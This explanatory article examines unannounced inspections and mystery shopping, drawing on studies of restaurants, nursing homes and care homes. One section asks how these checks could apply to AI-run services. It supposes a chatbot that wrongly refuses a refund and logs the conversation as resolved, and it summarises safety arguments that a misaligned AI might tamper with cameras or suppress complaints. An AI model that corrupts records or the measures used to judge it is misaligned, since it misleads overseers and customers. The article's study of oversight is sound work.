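# Unannounced inspections and mystery shopping: human checks on services, and whether they can work for AI-run ones

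## What inspectors and mystery shoppers see that reports leave out

Unannounced inspections and mystery shopping check a service without relying on what it reports about itself. In an unannounced inspection, an official arrives without notice, shows identification and looks round. In mystery shopping, a trained tester poses as a customer and records what happens, and the staff do not learn who the tester is. Regulators used such checks on restaurants, care homes, workplaces, shops and banks long before those places used artificial intelligence (AI). The checks have a further use now that some services use software both to answer customers and to compile the figures by which managers and regulators judge the service.

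On 2 February 2026 inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator of health and social care in England, began a three-day visit to Orchard House, a care home on the Isle of Wight. A resident had written "HELP" on a bedroom wall and said "I am a prisoner in my own room", according to the Isle of Wight County Press' *Isle of Wight care home Orchard House rated inadequate by CQC*. Three staff members told the inspectors that they had reported alleged abuse. Managers had neither entered these reports on the home's tracker for such allegations nor notified the local authority, according to the CQC statement in OnTheWight's *Isle of Wight care home drops from Good to Inadequate*. Anyone who judged the home by its tracker would have seen no sign of them. Other records were more useful. One resident complained of hunger and thirst, and the home's charts showed that by late evening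 this person had received less than half the recommended fluids.

The home had a history of this. According to CQC's *Orchard House Care Centre*, the regulator's page of past inspections, inspectors on an unannounced visit in June 2015 found that staff were not following the procedure for recording incidents, so senior staff did not know about the incidents. A report from senior staff would have left them out, even if it was honest.

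The CQC went to Orchard House in 2026 because concerns had already reached it, so the home is a poor guide to care homes in general. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, an audit by the inspector general of the US health department, gives a better idea of how much homes leave out of their reports. American nursing homes must record falls with major injury in their assessments of residents, and the government publishes fall rates based on those assessments. The auditors looked at falls with major injury that led to hospital stays for residents on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. Between July 2022 and June 2023, homes failed to report nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls, according to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report, so a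 family that chose by the published figure may well have picked a home that reported badly rather than one where few people fell. The auditors could find this out without visiting any homes because hospital stays are recorded elsewhere, but much of what goes wrong in a care home leaves no trace outside it.

### What each method can reach

*Regulation (EU) 2017/2394*, the European Union's law on enforcing consumer rules, requires member states to let their authorities enter any premises that a trader uses for business, copy documents and data, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. Authorities must also be able to make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary. A test purchase is a covert attempt to buy something to see whether the seller obeys a rule. Mystery shopping is broader, since the tester may ask for advice or make a complaint instead of trying to buy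 something.

Inspectors can check places that customers have no reason to enter, such as a medicines room. Under CQC's *How we inspect services* (2023), inspectors speak with residents, visitors, staff and visiting professionals, go through records, and examine the building's layout, safety and cleanliness. Inspectors who visited Orchard House outside normal hours found the medicines room unlocked, according to the Isle of Wight Observer's *Orchard House rated inadequate after inspection finds safety and dignity failings*. Inspectors also noted a "constant smell of urine" in the hallway of another home on the island, according to the BBC's *Care home in special measures after inspection*.

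However, everyone in the building knows who the inspectors are. The CQC usually gives care homes no warning of an inspection, according to the guide *What is the CQC (Care Quality Commission)?*, but once inspectors introduce themselves, staff can be on their best behaviour. Some staff still behave badly, as at Orchard House, where one mimicked a distressed resident while inspectors were present. Visits are also short. In January 2026, two inspectors from Northern Ireland's care regulator arrived unannounced at a home for up to 45 residents at 9.55 am and finished at 5.30 pm, according to RQIA (2026). They had to rely on records and what people told them to learn what happened there at night.

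A mystery shopper sees only the treatment that any customer would get, unless somebody recognises the test, and so would never have seen the tracker at Orchard House. CGAP's *Mystery Shopping*, a guide for financial regulators from a research group on finance for poor people, sets out the procedure. The regulator decides what it wants to learn and picks the products and channels, which may include a branch, a phone line or a web chat. A research firm draws up customer profiles, such as an inexperienced borrower who wants a small loan, and recruits people whose real circumstances are similar. The shoppers rehearse, make their visits, and then fill in a questionnaire with a supervisor's help. An analyst compares what each shopper heard with the known terms of the products, which may reveal that a clerk never mentioned a more suitable one. CGAP warns that the results are not statistically representative,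 and that in some countries a regulator cannot use them against a particular firm.

### The detection rate

The natural measure of a check is its detection rate, the share of the violations present in normal operation that the check finds:

detection rate = violations found ÷ violations present in normal operation

An inspector's report counts the violations found, but nobody can calculate what share of the total that is, because the inspection was itself meant to establish everything that is wrong on an ordinary day. A report of two violations could equally come from a sharp inspector in a clean kitchen or a careless inspector in a filthy one. Researchers have three usual ways around this problem, all of which answer a narrower question than the one they started with.

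One way to find out what inspectors miss is to inspect again, ideally more thoroughly. American states inspect nursing homes on behalf of the federal government, and federal teams re-inspect a small share of those homes. Under the rules in force by 2010, the federal team comes 10 to 30 working days later, with about as many people as the state sent, and reviews at least half of the residents the state team sampled. For each new fault, it decides whether the state inspectors should have caught it. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers 1,139 such comparisons from the fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In about 14% of them, the federal team found at least one serious deficiency that the state had missed (actual harm, or a danger of death or serious injury), and in about 70% it found at least one lesser deficiency that the state had missed. An earlier GAO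 report, from 2008, found that state inspectors most often missed poor care, such as failures to keep residents fed and hydrated or to prevent pressure sores.

The figures are old, and the government did not choose the homes at random. They also give the share of inspections in which the state team missed something, not the share of deficiencies it missed, so a team that found nine faults out of ten counts the same as one that found none. Federal inspectors overlook things too, and faults that both teams missed are not counted, so the true detection rate is probably lower than such a comparison suggests.

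When a test case has a known right answer, testers don't have to estimate what the service should have done. A researcher might send a shopper to a bank with needs that one product plainly fits best, or send an actor to a doctor with a fixed set of symptoms for which the correct treatment is settled. Researchers call these undercover patients "standardised patients". If the service keeps its own record of the encounter, the researcher can check whether a mistake appears there. The results apply only to the cases tested, so a clinic that handles scripted chest pain correctly may still mishandle other problems.

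The remaining substitute is to compare visits with and without notice. Suppose a kitchen has 10 violations on an ordinary day and an inspector notices 80% of the violations present. On a surprise visit, the inspector finds 8. If the manager hears of the visit beforehand and the staff fix 4 violations for the day, 6 remain and the inspector finds 4.8 on average. The inspector records 40% fewer violations, but the kitchen has 10 again the next morning. Measured against those 10, the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 48%. Obeying a rule only while a check is under way or expected is called temporary compliance.

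More generally, suppose the kitchen has *N* violations, the inspector notices a share *p* of those present, and the staff fix a share *f* before an announced visit. A surprise visit finds *pN* violations and an announced one finds *p*(1 − *f*)*N*. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 − *f*, which doesn't depend on *p*. An inspector who noticed only half of the violations would find 5 by surprise and 3 with notice, the same 40% drop. The comparison therefore measures how much people tidy up for a visit, but not how much every visit misses. It also assumes that the staff are equally likely to fix violations the inspector would notice and ones the inspector would miss. If the inspector notices 80%, and all 4 violations the staff fix are among the 8 the inspector would have noticed, the announced visit finds 4 and the drop is 50%. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection,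 and Diminished Deterrence*, put the actual drop at about 53% for five kinds of violation in one Arizona county's scheduled video inspections.

### Information and deterrence

Inspectors visit to find problems and to deter them, since people behave better between visits if they think an inspector might come. In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, a business compares the cost of obeying a rule with the penalty multiplied by its perceived chance of being caught. If the fine is $1,000 and the business thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, breaking the rule has an expected cost of $100, so an $80 repair is worth making.

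These two purposes can conflict, because deterrence makes the information harder to interpret. Makofske points out that when the chance of detection rises, businesses commit fewer violations and inspectors catch a larger share of those that remain, often at the same time. Suppose training raises the share of violations an inspector notices from 50% to 80%, and the kitchen's staff, knowing this, cut their violations from 10 to 7. The number found rises from 5 to 5.6, so the kitchen's record gets worse even though the kitchen is cleaner.

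The purposes can also call for different timetables. Knowledge of a nursing home becomes outdated, so a regulator who wants to stay informed about every home should visit each one at even intervals. But managers can then work out roughly when the next visit is due and relax until it approaches. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) estimated this tradeoff in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, using a model built from American nursing-home data. With the same number of visits, unpredictable timing would raise the number of lives that inspections save by 10%, but leave regulators with 2.7% less information about the quality of homes in the average week. That looks like a good trade, though the result comes from a simulation of one industry.

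Choosing whom to visit involves a similar trade-off. Inspectors who follow complaints, as the CQC did at Orchard House, probably find more problems and give badly run homes more reason to worry. But the average of their findings doesn't represent all homes. To get a representative average, inspectors have to choose homes at random and spend many of their days in places where little is wrong.

### When AI writes the record

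A business can now use AI to transcribe its calls, summarise its complaints and compile its monthly performance figures. Reporting is AI-mediated when an AI system wrote, filtered or compiled the records before a human saw them. In an AI-run service, an AI system decides what to tell customers, what to offer them and what to charge. If a company does both, the same model may serve customers and write the records of how it served them. This matters even if no one intends to hide anything. A summariser that drops unusual complaints does the same damage as a manager who leaves them off a tracker. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a refund and marks the conversation "resolved", there may be no colleague who remembers it differently.

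Some AI safety researchers fear something worse, that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would corrupt the measures people use to judge it. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that AI will make people much better at pushing up whatever they can measure, and that the measures will then stop reflecting what people wanted. One of his examples is law enforcement that drives down complaints, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints themselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, points out that a system that picks its actions by how good the camera footage will look could succeed by tampering with the cameras. Both texts argue from the way people train and use such systems, and neither reports an experiment. But the American fall rates, which come from forms filled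 in by nursing-home staff, already fit the pattern Christiano describes, because the published figures looked best where the reporting was worst.

Mystery shopping transfers fairly directly to AI-run services, since a person can type into a web chat as easily as walk into a branch. Inspection is harder to transfer. At Orchard House, the inspectors could try a door and ask three members of staff what they had reported. A chat service has no premises to walk through, and much of what an inspector could demand to see is records, some of which the system being inspected may have written.

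## Restaurant inspections: how much more a surprise visit finds

To measure how much staff tidy up for a visit, a researcher needs to compare expected and unexpected visits to the same kitchen. Comparing different kitchens could mislead, because an agency may give notice only to the ones it trusts. Health departments seldom run such experiments, but their routines sometimes create them by accident. The economist Matthew Makofske found three of these natural experiments in American inspection records. In each, whether staff knew an inspector was coming depended on something that seems to have had little to do with hygiene.

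### Los Angeles and Las Vegas: warned by the neighbours

Inspectors in Los Angeles County visit each restaurant and food shop one to three times a year without notice, more often where the food is riskier. Many of these businesses share a building, such as a hotel or a food court. When an inspector checks several of them on the same day, word can reach those inspected later, but a business inspected alone gets no such warning. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compares the results of 1,913 establishments that were each inspected both ways, using 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018.

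Inspectors found 7.75% more violations when an establishment was the only one inspected in its building that day. They also found 16.3% more major critical violations, the most serious kind in the county's code. These are rare, so the 16.3% increase amounts to one extra major critical violation in about 36 visits.

The true effect is probably larger. The county recorded the date of each inspection but not the time, so Makofske could not tell which establishment was inspected first on a shared day. That establishment is therefore counted as warned, although it had no warning. Suppose an inspector always checks two establishments on a shared day, and finds *S* violations in a kitchen that had no warning and *W* in one that did. The shared-day average is then (*S* + *W*)/2, which is lower than the surprise-day figure by (*S* − *W*)/2, half of the real difference. On that assumption, the Los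 Angeles figures would mean that surprise visits find about 17% more violations than warned ones.

Inspectors might also make a special trip to a kitchen they already suspect. Makofske thinks most single visits result from routine scheduling, since 962 of the 1,402 sites contained businesses in different risk categories, which the county inspects on different timetables. The results also held when he accounted for each establishment's previous score.

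The health district that covers Las Vegas records when each inspection starts. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses these times to identify the restaurant that an inspector reached first in a casino, hotel or shopping mall. Inspectors reached the others an average of 84 minutes after arriving in the building. The district gives five demerits for a critical violation and three for a major one. Across 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants, the same restaurant received 21% more demerits and 31% more critical violations when it came first than when it came later. Without comparing each restaurant with itself, the estimated difference in demerits would have been 46%, because the restaurants that usually come first have worse records anyway.

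In 84 minutes, a manager can remind the cooks to wash their hands but cannot replace the plumbing or get rid of mice. Makofske therefore separated lapses in procedure, such as unwashed hands, from faults that nobody could repair the same day. Inspectors found about 26% more lapses when a restaurant was the inspector's first of the day. For the faults, the difference was about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. If inspectors had started with the kitchens they expected to be worst, they should have found more broken equipment there too. Inspectors might also miss more later in the day because they are tired, but the gap stayed about the same when Makofske kept only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift.

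The district had already found a remedy by accident. It occasionally sent several inspectors to a large site together, and each started at a different restaurant at the same time, so every additional inspector added a surprise visit without an extra trip.

### Maricopa County: inspection by appointment

Food inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, normally arrive unannounced two to four times a year. On 20 May 2020, to protect people vulnerable to COVID-19, the county began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call. The inspector arranged a time in advance and told the manager to have a thermometer and a flashlight ready. Most other food businesses continued to receive surprise visits in person.

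Makofske compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not, using inspections from 2018 to 2022. He measured how each establishment changed from its own earlier record and compared that change with what inspectors found elsewhere in the same fortnight. Violations in the two groups had followed nearly identical trends before the switch, so it is reasonable to think they would have continued to do so without the switch.

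A drop in violations on video could have several causes. Staff may have tidied up for the appointment, or the camera may have missed things. The kitchens may really have become cleaner, because of the pandemic or because managers learned from carrying out the tests themselves. But managers who no longer feared a surprise visit might also let standards slip between appointments.

Makofske first looked at five violations that inspectors test for both in person and by video. They concern clean and sanitised surfaces, hot food temperature, cold food temperature, cooling time and cooling method. On a video call, the manager had to show the thermometer reading or the strength of the sanitiser, so the inspector should still have been able to spot a fridge that was too warm. But video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations, about 0.13 per inspection compared with 0.27.

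When surprise visits resumed, inspectors found the five violations about as often as before the switch, so the kitchens had not improved permanently. Lessons from the video calls cannot explain much of the drop either, because about 94% of it was already there at an establishment's first video inspection. Temporary compliance is therefore the most likely explanation. Some of the 53% may still be due to the format, since a manager who holds the thermometer can influence which shelf it measures.

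The managers' choices fit this account. In Maricopa County, the person in charge decides just before each inspection whether to receive a published letter grade, and cannot change the decision afterwards. Managers agreed to be graded about 80% of the time before the switch and about 85% of the time on video, so they seem to have known they would do well.

Video inspections found 39% fewer violations of all kinds than before. This drop reflects both tidying and violations the camera failed to show, and the study cannot fully separate the two. The overall drop is below 53%, even though the camera's blind spots add to the effect of tidying, because staff can correct a fridge's temperature before a call more easily than many other faults. Excluding the five tested violations, the rest fell by a little over a quarter, though this is a rough estimate because the two calculations use slightly different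 samples. Tidying explains some of that drop too, so the part due to the camera must be smaller.

When surprise visits resumed, inspectors found 25% more violations than before the switch to video, which suggests that deterrence had weakened. The county had not publicly announced the return, so at the first surprise visit most managers were presumably still running their kitchens as if the next inspection would be by appointment. Inspectors could again see everything they could in 2019, so the excess should reflect lower standards in the kitchen. In a later revision, Makofske puts the drop in violations found on video at 41% and the later excess over the original level at 28%.

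The extra violations were mostly minor. When Makofske gave the least serious violations a quarter of the weight of the others, the excess fell to about 15%. The kitchens were also fairly clean, so 25% more violations meant one extra in about six visits. By the second surprise visit in a row, the weighted count was close to its old level, so a single surprise visit may have restored most of the lost effort.

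This could still be consistent with the result for the five tested violations, which returned to their old level without overshooting. That result averages over all the later surprise visits, and fewer than a third of those were an establishment's first, so a temporary excess could easily disappear in the average.

Video inspection probably performed worse than the 39% figure suggests. The average inspection found 0.66 violations before the switch, about 0.41 on video, and about 0.83 at the first surprise visit afterwards. If the kitchens were in the same condition during the video period as at that surprise visit, video inspectors found only about half of the violations a surprise visit would have found. Comparing the video results with 2019 understates the shortfall because the kitchens had become dirtier in the meantime.

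Makofske reports how much *more* a surprise visit finds than an announced one in Los Angeles and Las Vegas, but how much *less* an announced visit finds in Maricopa County. If an announced visit finds 53% less, a surprise visit finds 113% more. The table gives both measures for each study.

| Place and measure | Warning | Surprise visit finds | Warned visit finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, all violations | Same day, and none for some "warned" kitchens | 8% more | 7% less |
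| Las Vegas, demerits | 84 minutes on average | 21% more | 17% less |
| Maricopa, all violations | Appointment, by video | 63% more | 39% less |
| Maricopa, five tested violations | Appointment, by video | 113% more | 53% less |

The gap is wider when the warning is longer, which makes sense if staff use the time to tidy up. The places, rules and measures differ too much to say firmly how much each extra hour matters, and none of these figures is a detection rate.

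Makofske calls remote inspections "a remarkably poor substitute for unannounced on-site visits" wherever a business can correct a violation between the booking and the call. They are cheaper, however, and a health department with few inspectors may ask where it could inspect less closely. He suggests moving some visits from lower-risk establishments with clean records to higher-risk ones that have just done badly. After the period of video inspections, severity-weighted violations rose by 46% among the higher-risk establishments with the worst inspections in 2018, but barely changed among those with spotless records that year. The 46% is imprecise because it comes from few establishments. Still, the swap looks feasible, since in 2018 inspectors recorded results as bad as the worst group's about 2,500 times among higher-risk establishments, while nearly 2,800 lower-risk establishments had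 no violations at either of their two inspections.

### The inspector's part in the count

Even on surprise visits, the number of violations reported depends on who the inspector is. Jin and Lee found in *A Tale of Repetition* (2018) that in Florida's records from 2003 to 2010, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors. They ruled out the possibilities that returning inspectors had become too close to the owners and that the state was sending new inspectors to worse restaurants. They think the inspector pays less attention on later visits, while the restaurant learns what its usual inspector cares about and concentrates on that, which it may be able to do even when it can't predict the date of the inspection.

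In an earlier study from the same state, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Jin and Lee (2013) examined the switch from paper forms to handheld computers. Until late 2003, inspectors filled in a two-page form with 55 broad categories of violation. Florida then gave them handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 specific items, such as cooking equipment that still had detergent on it. Jin and Lee used the first handheld inspection of each restaurant much as Makofske used the first surprise visit after video. The restaurant did not know about the new device, so its staff had presumably made the same effort as for a paper inspection. Inspectors recorded 11% more violations, and the increase must then have come from the inspectors rather than the restaurants.

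Inspectors with paper forms had therefore missed, or at least not written down, roughly one in ten of the violations that the same inspectors recorded with a better checklist. That is a minimum, since inspectors can still miss violations with a checklist. Most inspectors in a district started using the handheld device around the same day, and restaurants with bad records were no more likely to get a handheld inspection, so the state probably didn't just try the device on dirtier kitchens.

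Restaurants then seem to have responded by committing fewer violations. Each previous inspection with a handheld device reduced the number found by about 5%. Jin and Lee treat this as an upper limit on how much the restaurants improved, because inspectors who expect a cleaner kitchen may also look less hard. Outbreaks of foodborne disease provide some independent evidence that the improvement was real. Jin and Lee estimate that permanent use of the devices would lower the chance that a county has a restaurant-related outbreak in any 15-day period by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 4.5%. Few studies of restaurant inspection measure illness, which inspections are meant to prevent.

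An inspector's schedule also affects how many violations are cited. Ibanez and Toffel's 2017 draft of a study of thousands of food-safety inspections reports that inspectors cite fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, and fewer when a visit risks making them finish late. Inspectors who work late are "more prone to rush a bit and not be as meticulous", Toffel said in Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018). The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2019), also reports that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a place with worse compliance. If an inspector finds five or six violations at a McDonald's that had two last time, the grocery shop visited next will probably be inspected more closely than usual and cited for more violations, even if its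 own compliance hasn't changed.

Inspectors also know how their scores will affect a business. Los Angeles County scores its inspections out of 100 but requires most restaurants to display only a letter, and suspiciously many scores are exactly 90, the lowest that earns an A, according to Makofske's *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*. Some inspectors choose a smaller deduction when a letter grade depends on it. These inspectors seem to be stricter in general than their colleagues, who often choose the smaller deduction whether or not a grade is at stake. An agency that punished inspectors only for the suspicious scores might therefore punish its more reliable staff.

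These findings complicate Makofske's comparisons but don't overturn them. In the Los Angeles study, nearly every establishment kept the same inspector throughout, so a change of inspector can't explain the gap. In Las Vegas, Makofske allowed for differences between inspectors and tested directly for fatigue. Rotating inspectors, improving their checklists and inspecting the riskiest kitchens early in the day could all help health departments find more violations without adding visits.

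### The case for giving notice

Some health officials announce inspections because they want to teach restaurants about food safety as well as catch violations. In June 2002, Minneapolis began to alternate announced and unannounced inspections of its higher-risk restaurants. An announced inspection began with a long interview in which the inspector asked the person in charge about that kitchen's hazards and discussed how to control them. The inspector then walked through the restaurant as usual. An unannounced inspection was to follow within a year to check whether the restaurant had dealt with the problems.

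*Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the records of 1,314 inspections from June 2001 to August 2003. The typical restaurant had four critical and six non-critical violations at surprise visits, and two of each at the announced inspections that followed. The paper attributes the lower numbers to the programme's emphasis on discussion over enforcement. Makofske's results suggest another reason, that staff had cleaned up in advance.

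The better evidence comes from the surprise visits before and after the announced one, because staff had no warning of them. Before the announced inspection, inspectors cited 43% of restaurants because the person in charge did not know enough about preventing foodborne disease, compared with 30% afterwards. Citations for cross-contamination, such as letting raw meat touch salad, fell from 20% to 9%. Restaurants that had no announced inspection did not improve significantly on either measure over the same period.

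In most other respects the programme made no clear difference. Four less serious kinds of violation, including dirty floors and badly maintained equipment, became rarer in restaurants that had announced inspections, but also in those that did not. Cold storage did not improve. Citations for dirty food-contact surfaces rose from 32% to 40%, though this could be due to chance. The two successes involve knowledge and habits, which a long conversation might change.

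Reske and colleagues did not run a randomised trial. Inspectors had some freedom to decide which restaurants to visit and when, and the restaurants that received announced inspections had started out with more violations of several kinds. Restaurants with unusually bad results tend to do better the next time regardless. The effect of notice also can't be separated from that of the interview, because every announced inspection included both. An inspector could hold the same interview after an unannounced walk-through. To find out whether notice itself helps, a city would have to assign restaurants at random to an interview with or without an appointment, then judge both groups by later surprise visits. In randomised comparisons of this general kind in hospitals, surprise made little difference.

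Complaints are also a problem for the programme's supporters. In restaurants that had an announced inspection, complaints about foodborne illness rose from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months, while elsewhere they stayed at around 7. Reske and colleagues note that the announced inspections went to larger restaurants, which get more complaints because they serve more people. This explains their higher complaint rate but not its increase. The researchers also suggest that managers on better terms with their inspectors may have encouraged people to report illness. They could not check this, and there were too few confirmed outbreaks to settle the matter.

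Still, Minneapolis kept its surprise visits. The study gives some support for adding an announced, educational visit to an inspection programme, but none for replacing unannounced visits with it. A county that relied on announced visits alone would have no good way to know whether restaurants kept following its lessons after the day of the visit.

### Food factories and the supply of inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most food factories that supply Americans, has long inspected American plants usually without warning, while foreign plants have often had weeks to prepare. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants making food and medicines for the American market, after a pilot programme in India and China. If foreign factories resemble the kitchens in Maricopa County, inspectors should find considerably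 more problems this way. Surprise visits are harder to arrange abroad, however, because an inspector may need a visa, a local interpreter and the host government's cooperation.

The FDA also makes far fewer foreign visits than the law requires. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required it to inspect at least 600 foreign food plants in the first year and to double the number in each of the next five, reaching 19,200 a year. GAO reported in January 2025 that the agency had averaged 917 a year in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, about 5% of that target. It had also fallen short on inspections of American plants. In July 2024 the FDA had 432 food investigators to cover both, about 90% of the number it was authorised to employ.

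In Maricopa County, removing the warning roughly doubled what inspections found for the five tested violations. If it did the same for foreign inspections, a factory's expected cost of breaking a rule would double. Meeting the target of 19,200 visits would multiply that cost by about 21. Removing the warning is far cheaper because it needs few additional inspectors, but most foreign plants would still go years without an inspection.

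## Care homes in the United States and England: predictable visits and too few inspectors

American nursing homes are supposed to get an unannounced inspection about once a year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires states to inspect each home within 15 months of its last inspection and to keep the statewide average gap to 12 months or less.

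Gandhi and colleagues report that a team of up to five inspectors, including at least one registered nurse, spends an average of 4.9 days in the home. The team meets the managers, tours the building, chooses residents to interview in depth and then investigates particular areas of care, using a manual of almost 900 pages. It can cite a home for more than 200 kinds of violation, known as deficiencies. Between 2013 and 2019, inspectors found an average of 5.5 deficiencies per inspection. A home with deficiencies has to submit a plan to correct them, and inspectors return up to three times to check whether it has corrected them. These return visits nearly always end within 20 weeks.

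Homes have good reason to care about inspection results, because CMS publishes them and gives them the greatest weight in a home's star rating. A home that doesn't fix its deficiencies within six months may also lose its Medicare and Medicaid contracts. States keep inspection dates secret, but managers can estimate when the next inspection is due, because about 74% come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one.

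### How predictable timing affects residents

Gandhi and colleagues started with the risk of inspection, the chance that inspectors arrive in a given week if they haven't come since the last full inspection. This risk is close to zero for about 35 weeks and then climbs steeply. If managers respond to this risk, homes should be at their worst in the middle of the cycle, when the return visits are over and the next inspection is months away.

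To test this, the researchers needed a weekly measure of how hard each home was trying. Homes must submit payroll records that show how many hours each employee worked on each day, and they regularly assess every resident's condition and treatment. From these data for 2017 to 2019, the researchers took nine measures, including total care hours per resident, weekend hours, registered nurses' hours and the share of residents not given antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. They assumed that each measure partly reflects a single underlying level of effort:

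*x*ₖ = *λ*ₖ*e* + *ε*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is one of the nine measures, *e* is the home's effort that week, *λ*ₖ is the strength of the link between them, and *ε*ₖ is everything else that affects the measure. The method estimates the links from how the measures rise and fall together. The link is 0.99 for total care hours and 0.89 for weekend hours, but only 0.29 for antipsychotics and about zero for physical restraints. The "effort index" therefore mostly measures staffing, and would not show whether staff became kinder or washed their hands more often.

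Nursing homes' effort jumps during the inspection, stays somewhat above its mid-cycle level while return visits are possible, then flattens out until the next inspection becomes likely, when it rises again. Residents' survival follows the same pattern. When effort is one standard deviation higher, residents are 5.4% less likely to die within four weeks. Between inspections, effort varies by only roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to about two deaths per 10,000 residents over four weeks. American nursing homes have about 1.2 million residents, so even a change this small matters.

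Homes don't seem to look after sicker people in the middle of the cycle, which might otherwise explain the pattern. The researchers predicted each resident's chance of survival from age, illnesses and other facts recorded before admission, and found no detectable change in these predictions over the cycle. Homes can't improve the figures by sending dying residents to hospital either, because Medicare records deaths wherever they happen. The pattern also held when the researchers followed residents for up to a year, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. In states with shorter inspection cycles, homes raise their effort sooner, as you would expect if they are preparing for the next inspection.

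Almost all of the effect on survival comes from people in their first 90 days in the home, many of whom are recovering from a hospital stay. The researchers found little change in survival over the cycle for long-term residents. These residents may still be affected in other ways, since other outcomes, including the ability to eat, dress and use the toilet, also changed over the cycle for residents as a whole.

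### What other timetables would do

Nobody has tried a truly unpredictable timetable in nursing homes, so Gandhi and colleagues simulated one. In their model, a home decides each week how much effort to make. More effort costs more, and sudden changes are especially expensive because they require overtime, hiring or layoffs. If inspectors arrive, the number of deficiencies they find depends partly on the home's recent effort, *s*, which the model updates each week:

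*s* = 0.75 × this week's effort + 0.25 × last week's *s*

This week's effort counts for 75% of the total and last week's for about 19%, so anything a home did more than two weeks ago hardly matters. Managers who want a good result with as little work as possible should put off their effort until an inspection is likely.

In the data, homes make more effort when the risk of inspection is higher, but each increase in risk adds less effort than the last. This is the argument for unpredictable timing, which spreads the risk more evenly across weeks. Suppose effort equals the square root of the risk in percentage points. A home that faces a 2% risk every week makes an effort of about 1.4 every week. A home that faces an 8% risk in a quarter of the weeks and none in the rest makes an effort of 2.8 in the risky weeks and none in the others, an average of 0.7. Both homes are inspected equally often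 in the long run, but the first makes twice the effort on average.

The simulated gains are smaller than in this example, because the present timetable is only partly predictable and homes in the model can't change their behaviour while return visits are possible. The table gives the main results. Lives saved are per year, compared with no inspections. "Information" is the share of the regulator's uncertainty about homes' quality that inspections remove in an average week.

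| Timetable | Lives saved | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Present timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable timing | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed, known week | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more inspections, present timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more inspections, unpredictable timing | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Unpredictable timing would save another 92 lives a year with no extra inspections. Fixed dates would result in about 115 more deaths, and the regulator would learn almost nothing more than it does now. The present system is a compromise between the two that saves fewer lives than unpredictable timing would and gives the regulator little extra information.

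In the model, unpredictable timing would remove 1.5 of the regulator's 56 percentage points of information, a loss of 2.7%. But about 47 of those points come from knowing a home's usual standard through long experience, and only the remaining 10 or so depend on how recent the last inspection was. Unpredictable timing would remove about 16% of that smaller part. Gandhi and colleagues argue that the change would still be worthwhile, since a regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the present timetable. They also cite evidence that published information does little to change which homes people choose.

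The 15-month limit is a more practical obstacle. If homes were inspected every 53 weeks on average, with the same chance of inspection each week, about 29% of the gaps between inspections would be longer than 15 months and about 14% would be longer than two years. Congress would have to change the law to allow this, and then explain to some families why nobody had inspected their relative's home for two years. A state could get part of the benefit within the law by inspecting more homes soon after their last inspection, though each early visit would take inspectors' time away from homes that are due for one.

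The estimate of 886 lives covers only what homes do because an inspection might come. It leaves out the harm that inspectors prevent by making homes correct faults, and any benefit from the published ratings, so inspections as a whole probably save more. But the estimate depends on a link between effort and survival observed under the present system, and homes might respond to a new system in ways the model doesn't account for.

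### What homes change while inspectors are in the building

A separate study, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025), examines the jump in effort during the inspection itself, using payroll and resident records from over 15,000 homes. It compares the days around each inspection with days in the same home at least a month earlier or later, adjusting for the day of the week and the time of year.

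Staffing rose most on the day before an inspection ended, when nurses worked 8% more hours than usual and all staff together worked about 6% more, or 24 extra hours per home. Most of the extra nursing hours came from the home's own employees, not temporary workers. The share of nursing done by better-qualified staff also rose slightly. The day after the inspectors left, hours fell to the usual level or a little below.

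Homes also had fewer residents to look after. Admissions fell by 9%, perhaps because managers wanted a better ratio of staff to residents, or because they were too busy with the inspectors to settle anyone in. Temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by about 4%. In nearly all the additional cases, the resident went to hospital and then back to the same home. These residents were no frailer than usual, so it is less likely that the inspectors' presence simply led staff to notice who needed hospital care. It is troubling if homes move residents out to impress inspectors, but the extra discharges are rare. An average home has 0.23 temporary discharges a day, so a 4% increase is about one extra case a day for every hundred homes under inspection.

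Vaccinations against flu and pneumonia also went up. These did residents some lasting good, and the extra staff presumably helped too for the few days they were there.

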